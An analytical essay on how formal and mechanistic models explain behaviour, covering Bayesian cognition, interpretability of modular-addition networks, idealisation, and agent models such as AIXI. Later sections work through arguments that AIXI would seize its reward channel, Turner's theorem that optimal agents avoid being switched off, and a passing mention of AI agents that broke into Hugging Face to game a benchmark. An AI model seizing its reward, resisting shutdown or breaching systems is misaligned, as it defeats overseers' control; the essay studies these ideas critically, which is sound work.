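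In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that much Bayesian research on the mind tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. They compared it with behaviourism, which had set aside what goes on in the head too. They also worried that the models were too flexible. Modellers rarely measured the environment to which the mind was supposed to be adapted, and rarely compared several Bayesian models of the same task, so a good fit might reflect the modeller's choice of assumptions more than the mind.

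In *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued that people can behave as the models predict without their brains computing with probabilities. In the ridge experiment, for example, someone might have learned by trial and error to rely on sight when the picture is sharp and on touch when it is blurred. Their brain would not have to represent how large the errors are. Colombo and Seriès concluded that the models of the time were useful tools for predicting and organising results, but did not yet give mechanistic explanations. They thought this could change if the models also began to predict features of how the brain works.

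Nick Chater and several other leading Bayesian modellers replied that the fundamentalists Jones and Love criticised did not exist. They said Bayesian researchers did study algorithms and brain circuits, and did compare models. They had a further defence in Marr's levels, since a model at the computational level shows why a way of combining evidence suits the task. This is a real contribution, but unless evolution or learning has pushed people towards accuracy, the fact that a weighting is the most accurate one doesn't explain why they use it.

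The philosopher Michael Rescorla gave a different defence, which Siegel and Craver discuss. He argued that we can use a Bayesian model to answer Woodward's questions about what would have happened under different conditions, including what a person would have seen with a different prior. Experimenters can sometimes test these answers. People judging shape from shading tend to assume that light comes from above. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch objects whose shape implied that the light came from a different angle. This shifted their assumption, and the shift carried over to a different visual task, as it would if the tasks shared a prior rather than each relying on a separate habit. Fitting a curve could not have shown this, and the experimenters did not need to examine anyone's brain to find it.

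Siegel and Craver accept Rescorla's point and say that mechanists never denied it. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why it popped, because it shows that the heat made a difference. But the law only restates in mathematical form the fact that gases expand when heated, and explaining that fact requires describing molecules. In the same way, a true Bayesian model can explain why John saw a green circle, but it cannot explain why his visual system follows Bayes' rule.

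Siegel and Craver's view is more plausible and much less sweeping than the slogan that only mechanisms explain. They allow an explanation to cite either earlier causes or the workings of the mechanism, and require the workings only when the question is how a system manages to behave as it does. "Because her risk was 30%" can therefore explain why the assistant flagged a patient. But "because it weighs misses four to one" counts as a cause only if the assistant actually weighs them that way. Siegel and Craver assume, as Rescorla does, that the Bayesian model is right about the causes, which is usually in dispute for an AI system.

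### Networks that add on a circle

In small neural networks, researchers have compared a shared description of behaviour with the algorithms that produce it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Clocks work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

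The network had learned to use the clock face itself. It placed the numbers around a circle, turned each into an angle, and combined the angles using trigonometric formulas. It did this on five circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. Removing any of the five made its answers worse, but removing the other possible spacings did not.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks could also add in another way. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. In the pizza algorithm, it finds the point midway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design, and some networks seemed to use neither in pure form.

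The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. If two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, where it is hard to tell which line it is on. On a circle where the numbers go round k times, modulo p, the strength of the signal for a + b is

|cos(πk(a − b) / p)|

With p = 59, the number Zhong and colleagues used, both 24 + 26 and 10 + 40 come to 50, but the signals differ:

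| Sum | Clock, any circle | Pizza, numbers go round once | Pizza, numbers go round twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 + 26 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 + 40 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

A pizza network gets 10 + 40 right because a second circle makes up for the first. "It computes a + b modulo 59" is true of both kinds of network, and it is enough to explain why the answer to 10 + 40 is 50 and would have been 51 for 10 + 41. We can also predict from it that two fully trained networks will agree. But a researcher has to know the algorithm to predict what happens when every circle except the first is deleted. The clock network should favour the right answer as strongly for one pair as for another, while the pizza network should barely favour any answer for 10 + 40.

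The shared description also fits both a network that adds and one that remembers the answers. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers, so a table listing every answer would compute the same function. Nanda and colleagues found that their network first memorised the sums it was trained on, then gradually developed the circular method while its answers to new sums were still poor. Those answers improved suddenly after a long period of failure, but measurements inside the network showed the change coming.

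Whether two networks use the same algorithm may depend on how closely one looks. In 2025 Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the clock and pizza networks do use the same algorithm, if one studies whole groups of units rather than individual units. If they are right, the networks still differ from a lookup table, but the mechanist needs to say at what level of detail two mechanisms count as the same.

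### Explanation in mechanistic interpretability

Research of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to define its goal in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their terms, an account of a network is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activity, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. The clock algorithm would be a behaviourally faithful account of a pizza network but a poor explanation of it.

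They set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It is about the network itself and not the larger software system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
- It traces the causes from input to output, step by step and without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

The third condition excludes explanations by purpose. "It flags her in order to keep expected costs down" therefore doesn't qualify.

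Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether a network represents something. For the assistant's estimate of risk, the first test would be whether a probe can read the risk from the network's activity. The second would be whether the assistant flags less accurately when researchers remove that information. The third would be whether researchers can make it err in a predictable direction, for instance by copying the relevant activity from a high-risk patient's record into the processing of a low-risk one. Passing only the first test would show that the information is present, but not that the assistant uses it.

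A good explanation must do more than match the network layer by layer, because an exact copy of the network would do that perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it. How much to compress depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing safety requires more precision than making a rough adjustment. They leave open what makes one such explanation better than another.

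The first of the four conditions limits what this approach can explain about AI agents. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a group of agents may behave in ways that studying each one separately would not reveal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were exchanging messages, and an account of one agent's network would leave out the messages the others sent it.

They also think the whole enterprise rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It concerns systems whose inner workings contain explanatory knowledge, up to a level of complexity they have yet to define. The strong form holds that people can understand everything that matters to such a system's behaviour, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect a network's behaviour but which nobody could translate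 into human terms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the conjecture is true and invite others to prove or refute it. Modular addition supports the conjecture, but it is an easy case because the networks were tiny and had learned trigonometry that people already knew. If the conjecture is false for large language models, the mechanist can still maintain that only the mechanism would explain how they work, but nobody could use that explanation. A model in terms of beliefs and utilities might then be the best that people could do.

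### Leaving the mechanism out

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, argued in 2014 that some explanations are better without the mechanism. Her examples are canonical neural computations, operations that brains seem to perform in many places. One of them is normalisation, in which a nerve cell's response is its input divided by the sum of a constant and the combined input of a group of cells. If the cell's input is 20, the group's is 99 and the constant is 1, the response is 20/100, or 0.2. If the light becomes twice as bright, both inputs double and the response is 40/199, still about 0.2. The response therefore depends on how the cell's input compares with its neighbours', and hardly at all on the overall brightness.

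Neuroscientists have found normalisation in the visual systems of mammals and in the fruit fly's sense of smell, and different cellular processes appear to carry it out. The details of any one process would not explain why such different systems perform the same operation. Chirimuuta argues that they do so because normalisation codes information efficiently. Cells can fire only so fast, and dividing by the group's input makes good use of their limited range. This explanation also supports predictions about other circumstances, since signals with different statistics would call for a different code. Ross makes a related argument about nerve cells that fire alike despite different molecular mechanisms, using minimal models, which leave out the details on which such systems differ.

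The mechanist can answer that the formula for normalisation includes some mechanism, because it refers to a group of cells and their effect on one another. If efficient coding is common because evolution favoured it, the explanation also cites earlier causes, which Siegel and Craver accept. Both answers are reasonable, but in giving them the mechanist concedes Chirimuuta's main point, that adding cellular detail would not improve the answer to her question.

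The same question can arise about AI systems. Suppose ten suppliers build assistants with quite different designs, but all penalise a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm in training, and all ten assistants end up with a risk threshold of 20%. The best explanation of the shared threshold is that 20% minimises the expected penalty and that training pushes systems towards the threshold that does so. This explanation correctly implies that a penalty of nine to one would have led to thresholds near 10%, and a diagram of one assistant's circuits would add nothing to it. But it would not let us predict which of the ten assistants would change their thresholds if the suppliers corrected the assistants' risk estimates.

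## The view that idealised models explain although they are false

The explanation of why ten suppliers' assistants share a threshold of 20% falsely assumes that training finds the threshold with the lowest expected penalty. Suppliers stop training when the scores are good enough, and the best threshold for a limited set of records is rarely exactly 20%. Few people would reject the explanation for that reason. Physicists use idealised models without air to explain how bodies fall, and chemists use models without molecular collisions to explain how gases behave.

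Bokulich describes how the philosopher Julian Reiss turned the difficulty into a paradox about economics, made up of three claims: economic models are false, they nevertheless explain, and only true accounts explain. Many people accept all three, although the claims are inconsistent. On Friedman's as-if argument, a model only has to predict well, which avoids the paradox. Requiring a model's parts to match a mechanism avoids it by rejecting many idealised models. Anyone who thinks that such models explain has to say how a falsehood can be part of an explanation.

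### Reasons for including a falsehood

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealisations by the modeller's reasons for them. A Galilean idealisation makes a problem easy enough to solve. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance but had no vacuum, so he studied cases with little resistance and treated them as having none. Modellers expect to remove such distortions as their methods improve. A minimalist idealisation leaves out everything except the causes that make a difference, so modellers have no reason to remove it later. Modellers may also keep several models that contradict one another, because no single model serves every purpose. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, repeat Weisberg's example of the US National Weather Service, which forecasts best by using three incompatible models.

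The philosopher Ernan McMullin added the condition that modellers must have a theoretical reason for how they correct a Galilean idealisation, beyond a better fit to the data. Suppose the accurate-belief model treats the hospital assistant's risk estimates as exact, but the assistant flags a few patients at 18% and misses a few at 22%. The developers know how much blood tests vary from day to day. If they add an error of that size to the estimates and the corrected model reproduces the mistakes, the original model was roughly right. If they can match the record only by adding an exception for patients admitted on Tuesdays, they should suspect the original model, even if the corrected one fits well.

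Modellers often cannot fully correct a model's distortions. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have themselves idealised how such distortions are checked, and that a modeller can justify a distortion without completely reversing it. This weaker requirement is sensible, because hardly any model of a complicated system would meet the stricter one.

### Distorting what makes no difference

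The most widely held answer to Reiss's paradox comes from Michael Strevens, who divides an idealised model into a true part and a false part. The true part contains the difference-makers, which are the causes the model needs in order to entail the fact being explained. The false part distorts only factors that make no difference, and so indicates which factors can be ignored. For example, under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. Gas molecules collide with one another, but textbook explanations of the law often assume that they don't. At low pressure, a model that included the collisions would give the same answer. On Strevens's account, only the true part explains, which resolves the paradox.

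Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober count an idealisation as harmless if correcting it would not much change the predicted value. The explanation of the ten assistants passes this test if the question is why their thresholds are near 20% rather than 40%, because stopping training early might move a threshold by about a percentage point. It fails if the question is why one supplier's assistant has a threshold of 19% and another's has 21%, since that difference may be due entirely to when each supplier stopped training.

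The same test shows when it is safe to assume unlimited computing power, as most formal agent models do. The hospital's assistant needs only one comparison to choose between its two options, so the assumption does not change the predicted choice. But the chess engine searches only eight moves ahead and so rejects a queen sacrifice that an unlimited searcher would play, which means the assumption predicts the wrong move. Whether an idealisation is harmless therefore depends on both the system and the question.

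### Explaining why details do not matter

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, think that some models explain even though they share too little with real systems for Strevens's account to work. Their main example is the lattice gas, a crude model of a fluid in which point particles sit on a hexagonal grid and can move in only six directions. At each tick, every particle moves to the next point on the grid, and particles that meet turn by 60 degrees if their momenta cancel out. No real fluid works this way, but averaging over many particles reproduces the smooth flow of a fluid through a pipe, where speed follows a parabolic curve, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

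On their view, the explanation is a demonstration that the differences between the grid and a real fluid do not matter. Physicists can show this by renormalisation, which replaces each small block of a system with an average and then repeats the process at larger and larger scales. Systems that start out very different can end up the same, and physicists say that such systems belong to one universality class. In the class that contains the grid and real fluids, particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve certain quantities, and the system has certain symmetries. Renormalisation shows that these features are needed for the flow and that the remaining details are not.

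*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* tries to answer three objections raised by Marc Lange. First, if the grid explains the water because both belong to the same class, the water should equally explain the grid, and no physicist reasons that way. Second, belonging to the class looks like just another feature the model and the fluid share, so the account seems to be of the same kind as those it was meant to replace. Third, an explanation of the flow that cites a symmetry is not incomplete just because one can ask why the symmetry holds.

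The reply to the objection about direction is that the grid was never supposed to explain the water. The aim is to explain why so many different fluids flow alike, and showing that their details are irrelevant does that. This reply is convincing, but it makes the model less important than Batterman and Rice's title suggests. The objection about common features is harder to answer, since both sides agree that the grid and the water share locality, conservation and symmetry. Mark Povich argues in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) that renormalisation alone cannot show why the details are irrelevant, and that a minimal model can explain without such a demonstration. Despite these objections, someone who uses a caricature should have a reason, besides its success so far, for thinking that what it leaves out does not matter.

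We can give such a reason for the ten assistants. Any design that can place its threshold anywhere, and that training adjusts until the penalties are low, will end up with a threshold near 20%. The argument does not apply to an assistant that can sort patients only into bands of 0–10%, 10–30% and above, because its threshold could never reach 20%, however long it trained.

### What selection favours

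Optimality models in biology are the closest analogues of expected-utility models. They specify an organism's options and constraints, identify the option with the greatest benefit, and predict that natural selection has led the population to that option. For example, crows crack walnuts by dropping them. A higher drop breaks more shells but takes more energy, and crows drop their walnuts from about three metres on average. The trade-off explains this height without describing how a crow judges the height.

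Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, discusses eiders, sea ducks that winter in the Arctic and dive for mussels. Diving yields the most energy in the middle of their foraging period, when the current is slack, but eiders often dive most at the beginning and end, when the current is strong. In 2010 Joel Heath and colleagues divided a tidal cycle of 372 minutes into one-minute steps. At each step a modelled duck could rest on the water, dive, or climb out onto the ice, and the researchers calculated which sequence of choices would bring in the most energy, given how full its stomach was and how much energy it had stored. Models that included only the time available, or only the energy gained from diving, fitted the real ducks' behaviour less well than one that also included digestion. The ducks' timing makes sense as a compromise between avoiding strong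 currents and leaving time to grind up and digest mussels.

Rice thinks models like this are a counterexample to Strevens's view. They typically assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, offspring identical to their parents, and selection pressures that never change. These assumptions distort natural selection itself, which is the cause cited in the explanation. A biologist cannot remove them one at a time, because the mathematics depends on them. Rice concludes that such a model misrepresents its subject as a whole but can still explain a trait by showing what it depends on.

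He is right that no population ever evolved as the model describes. But Heath and colleagues set the current speeds and energy costs from observation, and the explanation depends on those values being right. If mussels took half as long to digest, the model's best timetable would be different, and the explanation is good only if real eiders would eventually have adopted something like that new timetable. Bokulich builds a general account on this idea, in which a model explains if it correctly captures how the fact to be explained depends on other things, and if there is a separate justification for trusting the model in the range where someone uses it. This account seems the best one for agent models. It requires a model to be right about what a behaviour depends on, but allows it to misdescribe the process that produced the behaviour. Strevens would not allow that misdescription if the process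 made a difference.

Some models are meant only to show that something could happen. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death over food or mates. Many biologists thought restraint must have evolved for the good of the species. In Maynard Smith and Price's game, a Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a Dove displays but retreats if attacked. Two Doves share the resource. If winning is worth V and an injury costs C, with C greater than V, the two strategies do equally well when a fraction V/C of the population plays Hawk. With V = 2 and C = 10, that is 20%. A Hawk then meets another Hawk a fifth of the time, for an average payoff of −4, and otherwise takes the whole resource, so its overall average is 0.8. A Dove gets nothing from Hawks and 1 from other Doves, which also averages 0.8. So selection acting on individuals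 can preserve restraint. Rohwer and Rice call this model explanatory but not an explanation, because it shows that restraint could persist but isn't meant to show why any real animals hold back.

### AIXI as a model of very capable agents

AIXI, an agent that considers every computable environment and plans to maximise reward, is a model of this modest kind. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agents, distinguishes two uses of such models. Some researchers develop a theory hoping that someone will eventually turn it into a program. Wyeth mostly wants an abstract model of superintelligent agents that he can use to draw conclusions about safety, and that model doesn't have to be runnable.

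Wyeth's example is his conclusion that AIXI probably seizes control of its reward mechanism by default. AIXI receives rewards through an input channel, and in some of the environments it considers, its actions can alter that channel. Suppose the channel carries at most 1 unit of reward per step and AIXI earns 0.6 per step by doing its assigned job. Over 1,000 steps, the job yields 600. If AIXI instead spends 50 steps without reward taking control of the channel and then receives the maximum, it gets 950. An agent that plans for total reward and has worked out that it can take control will therefore do so.

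The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* (2006) reports a condition suggested by the philosopher Ronald Laymon. An ideal is a guide to real systems only if their behaviour comes closer to the ideal behaviour as the systems themselves come closer to the ideal. Increasingly smooth table tops meet this condition for frictionless motion. A series of planners with increasing computing power, all of which plan for reward, might meet it for AIXI. A series of increasingly large trained networks might not, because a network can become more capable without ever planning for reward. Wyeth notes that AIXI plans to maximise its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward during training and afterwards runs whatever behaviour the training produced.

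Rice proposes in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* that an idealised model can explain a system's behaviour if both belong to the same universality class. Nobody has shown that AIXI and trained networks share one, and AIXI has no equivalent of renormalisation to identify which details of an agent matter.

Wyeth is comfortable using abstract models to predict that a safety plan will fail, but thinks that predicting success would require knowing that the model holds up under vast increases in intelligence. This caution about success is right, but predictions of failure need care too. The argument about reward counts strongly against a plan to make a capable system that plans for reward safe by rewarding it for good work, but counts little against a plan that aims to train a system that does not plan for reward.

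A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers to place theorems about AI on a spectrum. At one end are theorems about the exact code of an AI system. Next come theorems about an algorithm that resembles the code but is too slow to compete, and then theorems about an algorithm that only inspired the code. AIXI is at the far end. The commenter would also ask how good the evidence is for each theorem and whether its assumptions are testable. The second question matters most for AIXI, because a proof about AIXI can be correct without giving any reason to believe that a given language model resembles it.

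In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends the field of that name, which studies what agents are in general and is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would help. The powerful agents he wants to understand did not exist when he wrote, and he thinks researchers need to understand the information they already have more than they need new information. He compares the field to the theory of computation. People needed some experience of calculation to think of a computing machine, but could then work out much of the theory without experiments.

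One commenter replied that people and existing AI models are both partly agent-like, and that a theory that applies to neither is unlikely to be right about their successors. The commenter added that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that most elegant theories turned out not to describe the world. Another commenter pointed out that experiments often fail too, and that ideas such as Turing machines and information theory began with thought. Both are right about the history, but the first has the stronger argument about explanation. A theory of what agents could be like needs no experiments, just as the Hawk–Dove game needed none, but a claim that a particular system behaves as it does because it is such an agent needs evidence about that system. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, so researchers can at least check which parts of the theory describe them.

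### Optimal policies and power

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known formal result about what agents tend to do, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example illustrates most of the idea. An agent can either let itself be switched off or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different final state. Being switched off is a fourth final state, and the agent goes to whichever state has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. The switched-off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the other three gets it in 18, so the optimal policy is to avoid being switched off in three-quarters of the assignments.

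Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the best result the agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards in the example are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, being switched off has an average value of 1/2, and being in the room has an average value of 3/4, because the agent can take the best of three. The general theorem covers environments with a suitable symmetry, where one choice leaves open a copy of every option the other does, plus others. If a reward function favours the narrower choice, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the wider choice as favour the narrower one.

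The theorem explains a fact about goals. People had argued informally that an agent could want almost anything and still have a reason to stay switched on, and the theorem shows when and why that is so. This largely fits Strevens's account of explanation, because the theorem shows that the particular reward mostly makes no difference. But "tend to" here means "for most reward functions", which doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce a system that avoids being switched off. Developers do not choose rewards at random, training does not usually find an optimal policy, and a trained system may not be choosing among final states at all.

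Turner himself partly corrected the idealisation. In a 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli, he showed that agents need not be optimal for a result of this kind to hold. It is enough that their decision-making can be redirected, so that changing some parameter would make them pursue a different outcome about as successfully. Optimality was therefore a largely harmless idealisation, but the conclusion still depends on whether real training redirects a system in that way. Turner has since objected to people citing his results as if they showed that trained systems have an incentive to seek power. He has written that he stands by the 2022 paper but has considered retracting the earlier one.

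His reservations concern what Bokulich calls justification, the separate argument that a model applies to the system in question. They do not show that the theorem is false or that power-seeking is unlikely. If researchers found that an AI agent compared the likely results of being switched off and staying on, and preferred staying on because it could then finish its task, the theorem would help explain why agents with other tasks might do the same. Without such evidence, an agent that resists being switched off might equally have learned to do so from stories about robots.

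### Reward as a cause of the policy

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that trained systems are optimising the thing that their developers reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the network's weights according to a rule:

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the size of each step and R for the reward. The last term is the direction to move the weights to raise the probability of action a after history h. The reward multiplies the size of the change, so a large reward makes the preceding action more likely in similar situations and a negative reward makes it less likely. The rule doesn't require the network to represent R, predict it or prefer more of it, and it no longer runs once training ends.

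Net energy over the tidal cycle explains the eiders' timetable, because ducks with other timetables left fewer descendants. It does not follow that a duck adds up energy over 372 minutes. Likewise, the penalties in training can explain the assistant's threshold, but it is only a hypothesis that the trained policy is now pursuing the reward.

The hypothesis may sometimes be right. A network that can model its own training might come to aim at reward because doing so scores well in many tasks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have cared a great deal about how the benchmark would score them. Turner's argument is compatible with this, but it rules out inferring a system's goal from its reward function alone, as people do when they treat AIXI as a model of any system trained by reinforcement learning.

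### Predicting how networks learn from examples

An optimality explanation of a trained network is most convincing when it makes predictions that could easily have failed. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), by Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, comes closest to meeting this standard. It is about the ability of transformers, the type of network behind language models, to learn a task from examples in their input without changing their weights.

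One of the tasks involves urns of coloured balls. During training, the network is given draws from a fixed number of urns and learns to predict the next ball. It could act as a memorising predictor, which stores the training urns and infers which of them the draws probably came from, or as a generalising predictor, which allows for any mixture of colours. Suppose training used just two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the network is then given three red balls in a row. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the first urn and gives the next ball a 90% chance of being red. The generalising predictor, if it starts by treating all mixtures of two colours as equally likely, gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%. After twenty reds it gives about 95%, while the memorising predictor is still at 90%, because no training urn has a higher share of red balls.

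Wurgaft and colleagues asked which strategy a network should favour at each stage of training if it must balance accuracy against complexity. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training urns, but it is more complex because it has to store them all. Their model expresses this balance roughly as

log odds of memorising = (weight of training so far) × (gain in accuracy) − (cost of extra complexity)

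and it predicts the network's output by averaging the two predictors according to these odds. Take some invented numbers, with a gain of 0.01 and a cost of 5. When the weight of training is 200, the log odds are −3, so memorising gets about 5% of the average. At 500 the strategies are equal, and at 1,000 memorising gets over 99%. That would explain something researchers had already noticed, that a network may first learn to generalise and later lose the ability. If twice as many urns halved the gain and doubled the cost, the strategies would be equal only at 2,000, four times as late.

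Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the real model's three adjustable numbers to the networks' behaviour. They tested it on the urns, on fitting straight-line relationships and on sorting items into two classes, varying how many tasks the networks trained on and for how long. The model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using their weights. It also correctly predicted that the switch from generalising to memorising would come disproportionately later as the number of training tasks grew.

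Some of that fit was expected, because researchers already knew that one predictor or the other described such networks well under many conditions. The timing of the switch is a better test, because the same few numbers had to account for it across many combinations of tasks and training lengths. The model also predicts what would have happened with more tasks or less training, and the experiments tested those predictions. By Bokulich's standard, it explains why these networks adopt the strategies they do. It does not establish that a network contains two separate predictors and averages them, or that the network measures complexity. It is also unclear how to apply the model to a large language model, because nobody can write down the short list of candidate strategies for one.

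### Telling a good idealisation from a bad one

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, applied this way of thinking to the tools that companies use to explain their AI systems' decisions. Critics had argued that such explanations are bound to be wrong, because one that matched a complicated system perfectly would be as complicated as the system. In *SIDEs* (2024), Sullivan answers that falsehood cannot be the problem, since the sciences are full of useful falsehoods. Sullivan asks whether a tool's distortions belong to a successful idealisation or make its explanations deceptive, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

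Suppose a tool reports that the hospital's assistant flagged a patient because of her blood pressure, and ignores how blood pressure interacts with age. If the interaction made no difference in her case, and lowering her recorded blood pressure would have removed the flag, the report is a fair simplification. If the assistant would have flagged her anyway because of her age, the report misleads the doctor about why the patient was flagged. Sullivan examined two kinds of popular tool: those that score how much each input mattered, and those that describe what change to the inputs would have altered the decision. She concluded that both kinds currently fail as idealisations, and suggested ways to repair them.

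A good match on familiar cases is not enough to pass. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), the computer scientist Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with clear rules, such as closing brackets in the right order, and then built simplified versions of them. For instance, they kept only the main directions of variation in a network's internal activity, or grouped similar states together. The simplified versions closely matched the original networks on data like the training data, but less closely on new kinds of data, such as brackets nested more deeply than any the networks had trained on.

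Sometimes the network handled the new data and the stand-in did not, so a researcher who trusted the stand-in would have underestimated the network. In other cases the stand-in followed the rule better than the network did, which would have led the researcher to overestimate the network. Overestimating is the more worrying error for formal agent models, because they usually describe systems as more orderly than they are. A hospital that relied on such a model would expect its assistant to handle unfamiliar patients correctly, and would have no reason to check the cases it got wrong.

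## Whether a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

If a modeller may assign utility to anything, including the system's own actions, every policy that doesn't choose at random maximises some utility function, so no behaviour could show that the system is not an expected-utility maximiser. By contrast, the simplified networks in Dan Friedman's experiments gave wrong answers on unfamiliar data, so researchers could see where the simplification failed.

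### A utility function for every policy

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed agents that maximise a utility function over their whole history of actions and observations. Any agent can be written in this form, so no pattern of behaviour is common to all of them.

Take any deterministic policy π, so that π(h) is the one action it takes after history h. Give a complete history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one that π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise:

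u(history) = 1 if aₜ = π(everything before step t) at every step t, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows π produces only histories with a utility of 1, whatever its environment does, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because no history has a utility above 1. A policy with any chance of departing from π has a lower expected utility. So π is the only optimal policy, apart from those that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

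It matters that a single departure loses everything. Suppose the modeller instead gave one point for each matching action, and π ended the run at the third step. Following π would earn 3 points. An agent that departed from π only at the third step and matched it for the next 97 would earn 99, so π would not be optimal.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a version of the proof in which rewards are assigned to single steps. An action earns 0 if the policy ever takes it in that state, and −1 if it doesn't. This covers policies that choose at random, but only by giving the same reward to every action they might take. A mouse that goes left at a fork 90% of the time earns 0 in either direction, so it is optimal, but so is a mouse that always goes left or one that always goes right. No choice of utilities can avoid this tie because, as in McGregor and colleagues' proof,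 a random choice can do no better than the best of the options it mixes. The utilities therefore give the mouse no reason to go left 90% of the time rather than 50%.

A modeller can get round this by rewarding randomness itself. The entropy of a choice measures how unpredictable it is. For two options taken with probabilities q and 1 − q, it is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If going left is worth 2.2 more than going right, and the mouse also values the entropy of its own choice, the total value is highest when it goes left 90% of the time. But this mouse cares about the probabilities as well as the outcomes, so it is not maximising expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

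### What the constructed utility function explains

Saying that a system took an action because the action maximised Dewey's utility function only restates that the system followed its policy. The action maximises the function only because the policy prescribes it. A program that chose actions by maximising this function would first have to run the original policy to find out which action scores 1, and it could then take that action without using the score.

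The function doesn't help with prediction either, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy. Suppose an observer has recorded ten yes-or-no decisions and wants to predict the next ten. The system could continue in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and for each of them some utility function of this kind fits both the record and that continuation.

Even if every behaviour fits some utility function, a utility function is informative if the modeller chose it from a limited range that could have failed to fit. Similarly, anyone can draw a sufficiently wiggly curve through any ten points on a graph, but a scientist who finds that ten points fall on a straight line has learned something, because the points might not have lined up.

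The Allais choices illustrate how much depends on the range. No utility function over sums of money fits the common preferences for the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. Now let the modeller distinguish ordinary nothing from the nothing someone gets after turning down a certain $2,400. Give ordinary nothing a utility of 0, $2,400 a utility of 1, $2,500 a utility of 1.04 and the disappointing nothing −1. In the first choice, the certain sum is worth 1 and the gamble is worth

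0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.993

In the second choice, where nothing was certain, the chance of $2,500 has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.04 = 0.343, against 0.34 for the chance of $2,400. Both choices now maximise expected utility. The new description may well be true, since people dread that kind of disappointment. But a modeller who adds another outcome whenever a choice appears to violate the axioms will never find anyone who violates them.

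### Coherence arguments

People have used theorems about expected utility to argue that advanced AI will pursue goals, perhaps at our expense. These coherence arguments start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it would act as an expected-utility maximiser. Proponents conclude that it would be goal-directed, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

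Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. A modeller can describe it as maximising a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it has no aim to frustrate. Even an agent that pays to trade in circles loses out only if it cares about what it ends up with, since it may be paying for trading it enjoys.

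Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI systems, but he based this on empirical reasons, such as what people want the systems to do. He concluded that the theorems cannot replace those reasons.

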